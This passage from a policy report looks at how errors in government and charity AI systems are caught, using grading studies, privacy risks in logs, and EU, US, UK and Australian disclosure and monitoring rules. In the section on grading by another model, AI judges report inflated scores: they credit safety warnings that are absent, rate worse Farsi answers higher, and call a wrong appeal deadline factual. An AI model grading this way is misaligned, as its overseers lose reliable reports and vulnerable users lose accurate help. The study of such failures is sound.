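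Who does the testing also affects the result. When the Nigerian non-profit HelpMum compared its health models with an ordinary one, the doctors grading the answers did not know which model had produced each answer, according to *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026). This helped guard against favouritism, since HelpMum's own staff were among the researchers. NORC, an American research organisation, had five employees from outside the project test its assistant THIA with 28 prompts, some repeated or reworded. Such a test could have caught the inconsistency that New York's auditors found, though 28 prompts cover very little of what the public might ask.

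Prepared questions are especially useful after an update. If NEDA had asked Tessa the same 50 questions about dieting every week and compared the answers, it would have had a good chance of noticing the generative feature, whether or not Cass had mentioned it.

### Grading by another model

Few charities can afford to have experts read thousands of conversations in several languages, so some use a second model to grade the first, but both models may make the same mistake. Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* reports that the automated judge in the linguists' study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which graded its own answers as well as those of two competing models. Across 655 evaluations, the linguists found 241 differences in tone and empathy between languages, while the judge found 159. When assessing fairness, people often chose "unsure", but the judge never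 did. In several cases, the judge gave credit for a safety warning that the answer did not contain. Respond Crisis Translation has an interest in showing that human linguists are needed, but the scores are public, so others can check them.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study from Mozilla.ai, compared three automated graders with a person fluent in Farsi, using 30 asylum questions in both English and Farsi. One grader, FlowJudge, scored answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). The table gives the average scores, combining FlowJudge's results under English and Farsi versions of the grading policy.

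| Model and language | Person | FlowJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 4.53 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.60 |
| Mistral Small, English | 4.10 | 4.53 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.74 |

The human evaluator thought all three models did worse in Farsi, but FlowJudge gave two of them higher marks in Farsi. An agency that relied on FlowJudge could have concluded that its Farsi speakers were getting the better service. Some of these gaps are small, and they depend on one person's judgement of 30 answers.

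Another grader, Glider, was too strict and much less stable. Translating the grading policy from English into Farsi changed its scores by at least two points for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on the model. It also criticised one answer for using names that did not appear in it. A third grader, based on GPT-5-nano, sometimes confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer.

The graders assessed whether answers were factual, although they could not look anything up. One question was how long an Iranian in Milan had to appeal against a refusal of asylum. The models' answers ranged from about 15 to 30 days, and FlowJudge gave one of them credit for being factual. Someone who relied on the longer period when the shorter one applied could miss the deadline and lose the right to appeal.

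The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may grade better, particularly if they can search official sources. An agency can check this by having people grade a random sample of the answers the model graded in each language and comparing the scores. Automated grading is still useful for choosing which conversations a person should read first, though a mistaken high score may mean that nobody reads the conversation. A mistaken low score takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

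### Logs that could endanger people

The conversations most worth checking can also be the most dangerous to store. In one of the Mozilla.ai test questions, an Iranian asylum seeker's parents want to send money abroad in cryptocurrency. A log of a real conversation like this could expose the parents if the Iranian authorities obtained it. An undocumented mother who asks how to enrol her child in school may reveal where the family lives.

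Removing names helps protect privacy, and the MATRI and HelpMum teams both removed identifying details from the conversations they used. But a town, a date of arrival and an unusual illness may together be enough to identify someone. Agencies can reduce the risk by letting only a few trained staff read a small sample and by deleting the rest. They could then no longer find everyone who had received the same wrong answer.

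New York said it would use MyCity's questions to improve the answers but otherwise delete the data within 30 days. The Markup published its investigation about five months after the launch. By then, most of the early conversations should have been deleted. An operator with such a rule has 30 days to find a wrong answer if it wants to warn the people who received it.

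## What must operators disclose, monitor and report?

A benefits office can choose to read its chatbot's logs or review a sample of its own refusals. Several governments now require public bodies to make some checks of this kind when they use AI. The requirements help with different steps of the detection chain. If a refused claimant is notified that software helped to make the decision, she can consider that the software may be at fault rather than her, and an explanation lets her check the reasoning. A right to complain gives her somewhere to report the error. Monitoring can find errors that nobody reported, and people outside the operator can learn about errors from incident reports.

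| Step | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US memorandum M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | UK transparency standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people a system was used | Notice to each person | Public list of uses | Public record |
| Explain a decision | On request | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | No duty |
| Take complaints | National regulator receives them | Agency invites feedback "where appropriate" | No duty |
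| Monitor results | Operator and supplier | Agency | No duty |
| Report incidents | To the national regulator | No duty | No duty |

The European rules are the most demanding, but most of them do not apply yet.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less clear whether this covers a model that only picks out claims for staff to check.

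Suppose a city introduces a model in 2028 to help decide benefit claims. The EU AI Act requires the city to assess the risk to people's fundamental rights before using the model. The assessment covers who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the model and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The city must also send the results to a national regulator (the "market surveillance authority") and register its use of the model in an EU database.

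Once the model is running, the city must tell applicants about it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the city has reason to think the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the regulator and suspend use of the model. A refused applicant can ask what part the model played and what the main elements of the decision were. Anyone who believes the city has broken the Act can complain to the regulator.

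The supplier must report a serious incident to the regulator, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model underpaid 5,000 families by €20 a month, that might not count as a serious incident, although an operator would want to know about it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and many of the national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. So an agency that starts using a model in November 2027, without significantly changing its design afterwards,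 can wait more than two and a half years before assessing it or telling applicants about it.

The new 2030 deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems appears in a paragraph about systems already in use, so a benefits agency that launches a new high-risk model in 2028 must comply from the start. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, is misleading because it gives the 2030 date without limiting it to systems already in use.

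The amendments left some articles on the original timetable, including those on registration, incident reports and the right to an explanation. These have formally applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. A claimant who asks for an explanation today would therefore probably face a dispute over whether she has a right to one.

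Operators clearly do have a duty to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Disclosure would not have helped the New York landlords whom MyCity misinformed about housing vouchers, because they knew it was a chatbot and still believed it.

The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. Operators may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. An agency therefore has less reason to claim that privacy law prevents it from checking how its model treats minorities. But the amendments state that operators of systems that are not high-risk, and public bodies that only use a high-risk system, have no obligation to check for bias.

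National regulators received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but each can use them only once its government has established it, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out. Each country also decides how far to allow fines against its own public bodies. If a benefits office uses a chatbot from a company that also built the underlying model, the EU's AI Office supervises the company, while the national regulator supervises the benefits office. A regulator that suspects the company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, which then has up to four months to say whether it will. None of these regulators can compel a UN aid agency, because it has immunity.

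### High-impact AI in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that AI used to decide benefit claims or detect benefit fraud is high-impact. The same presumption applies to AI translation that directly informs a decision, so the rules could cover the kind of machine-translation error that leads officials to refuse asylum applications.

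Agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff and arrange human oversight. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. Where appropriate, people affected should have access to human review and an appeal, and the agency must invite feedback. But these rules do not require the agency to tell a claimant that it used AI in her case, so she may not know that there is anything unusual to appeal.

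Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about this for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in operation, and had withdrawn four others or returned them to development. The State Department's published list had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The health, justice and homeland security departments were among those that neither answered nor published an update.

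An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool that the department did not classify as high-impact.

Removing the high-impact label is simpler, because none of the requirements then apply. The Department of Energy did this for two office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Those decisions may well be correct, since office assistants rarely make decisions about people's benefits.

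A case at the health department is more worrying. The department receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of migrant children who have left its care. In 2024 it listed an AI tool to help prioritise the backlog, and labelled it as affecting safety. The 2025 list has a very similar tool that extracts details from the reports, with no mention of prioritising them. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the department decided the tool was not high-impact because its output was not a principal basis for decisions. But if the tool leaves out a sentence about abuse, a busy official working from the extracted details may never see it.

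The health department listed nearly 450 uses of AI and labelled two as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses across all agencies, about 12% of the roughly 3,600 reported. Agencies first presumed another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that many of these decisions relied on the argument that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelie Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI rules, suggests asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which would be much easier to judge.

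OMB can ask agencies for evidence of compliance, but the memorandum sets no fines. Outsiders can still compare the labels in the published lists from year to year, which is how reporters noticed that the health department had dropped the label from its earlier systems.

### Records in Britain, reform in Australia

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to describe an algorithm they use. The government introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in 2024, by policy rather than by law. By April 2026 there were 125 published records, all but nine of them released since the start of 2025 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Nobody has published a full count of the algorithms that should be recorded, so the number of records does not show how complete the collection is.

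The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published 12 records under the transparency standard. One covers the machine-learning model it has used since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. DWP withheld details in 17 of that record's fields, including how much data the model uses and how the department collects it, saying fraudsters could exploit them. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project warns that departments risk "marking their own homework", because the standard has no process for challenging such a decision. Someone refused the same details under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator and appeal.

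DWP's separate fairness assessment of the same model, published in July 2025, was more useful. Campaigners had been pressing for the full assessment. It found that the model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, although those flags were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it expected and promised to retrain it. A description of the model's purpose and data would not have revealed the problem with age, because finding it required examining the model's results.

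In 2023 Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. Under the framework, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, people would have a clear route to a review, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested giving an official body the power to audit these systems. The Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation on a framework in November 2024. The employment department had shelved its own safeguards to wait for the new rules.

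A narrower duty under Australia's Privacy Act starts on 10 December 2026. Federal agencies and many businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would have applied to Robodebt. But a policy could truthfully state that a program used tax records to calculate debts without mentioning that it averaged a year's income over 26 fortnights.

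### Two statements about the same department

On 9 October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also asked what proportion were upheld and how the results differed between groups such as age bands. DWP replied on 22 October that it does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

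Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to identify Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

Both statements can be true. A review checks whether an award is correct, and DWP's reply listed these reviews separately from its fraud staff's work. If a model selects a claim for review and the official reviewing it suspects fraud, the official makes the referral. The model has not referred the claim "directly", although the official might not have reviewed it otherwise.

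The same reading covers the older model for advances. It sends risky requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. DWP had already told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had rejected about 7,000 of these requests over three years, and had published some results by age and nationality. DWP could have given Spencer this information, but because he used the word "investigation", it could answer a narrower question.

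The difference matters little to a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements because a model selected her. MPs would learn more by asking how many claims any model had selected for any kind of extra check, how many of those claims turned out to be correct, and how these figures differed between groups. The answers would not depend on what DWP calls the check or who formally makes the referral.

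### What a charity can learn from a register

Some governments publish registers of their algorithms so that outsiders can hold them to account. In August 2026, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how well this worked in an unnamed Dutch city. The city's register listed 18 algorithms in use, from which they chose Avola. It applies welfare law as fixed rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies. Eight people took part: four city employees, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from non-profit groups.

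The register mentioned a complaints procedure, but one of the non-profit workers could not tell from it how the city would handle a complaint. According to the researchers' interviews, complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. If Avola misapplies a rule to 200 people, their complaints could go to dozens of caseworkers, who might correct individual decisions without realising that the software was at fault. De Troya and colleagues did not find that this had happened, but they found no evidence that anyone analysed the complaints together.

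The register also stated that the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it had found. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, which noted that nobody tracked error metrics and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city could not know that errors were marginal without counting them. A city employee thought the assessment lacked detail because the city had too little expertise or money to do it properly.

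This was a small study of one entry in one register, and the city was unusually cooperative. Registers can also be useful inside an organisation, because staff have to find out what systems they have before they can list them. But an outsider needs the number of decisions, the error rate and how it was measured, and the number of complaints that led to a change. The city had no error rate for Avola, so it could not have published one.

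### Would any of this have shortened a known delay?

Many of the best-documented failures would fall outside the newest rules. Robodebt, the Arkansas care formula and Michigan's MiDAS all only followed rules written by people. OMB's definition of AI excludes such systems, and the AI Act is also meant to exclude simple software of this kind. The European boundary is not entirely clear, because a list added in 2026 includes some "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI. The OMB memorandum also covers only federal agencies, while Arkansas and Michigan ran their own systems.

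Australia's unlawful payment cancellations are the case in which such duties seem most likely to have helped, had they applied. If officials had accepted that the outside lawyers' first warning pointed to a serious risk to people's rights, a European-style duty to suspend the system could have stopped it almost ten months sooner. If they had waited for the draft legal advice, the duty could have stopped it about four months sooner. With a 15-day reporting deadline, an outside body could have learned of the problem more than a year before the department briefed the Ombudsman.

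Disclosure and incident-reporting duties would probably have helped less with Robodebt. Critics already understood income averaging in early 2017, so telling the public about it would have added little. A duty to report incidents applies only once someone recognises an incident, and senior officials insisted for years that the scheme was lawful. An auditor with the power to demand the 2014 legal advice might have ended the scheme much sooner.

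In Arkansas, a right to an explanation might have exposed the formula's problems before anyone went to court, because the officials in charge could not explain it. But the state could have answered each request with the 18-page assessment report it already gave people, which did not reveal the software fault. To be useful, the explanation would have needed to include the calculation.

HMRC's Child Benefit checks used data matching, so they too would fall outside the American definition. They also show a weakness in the memorandum's exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration, in which agencies need to apply the safeguards only "where practicable". If HMRC had measured the harm its pilot did to eligible families, it could have changed the process before the rollout.

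The AI Act may already have affected Sweden's machine-learning model for choosing which parents to investigate. When the agency switched the model off in 2025, before the Act's main duties applied, it gave the need to assess the model against the Act as one reason among others, so the Act's own effect is uncertain. Under the current timetable, an agency in the same position could keep running an unchanged model until August 2030 without having to act under the high-risk rules.
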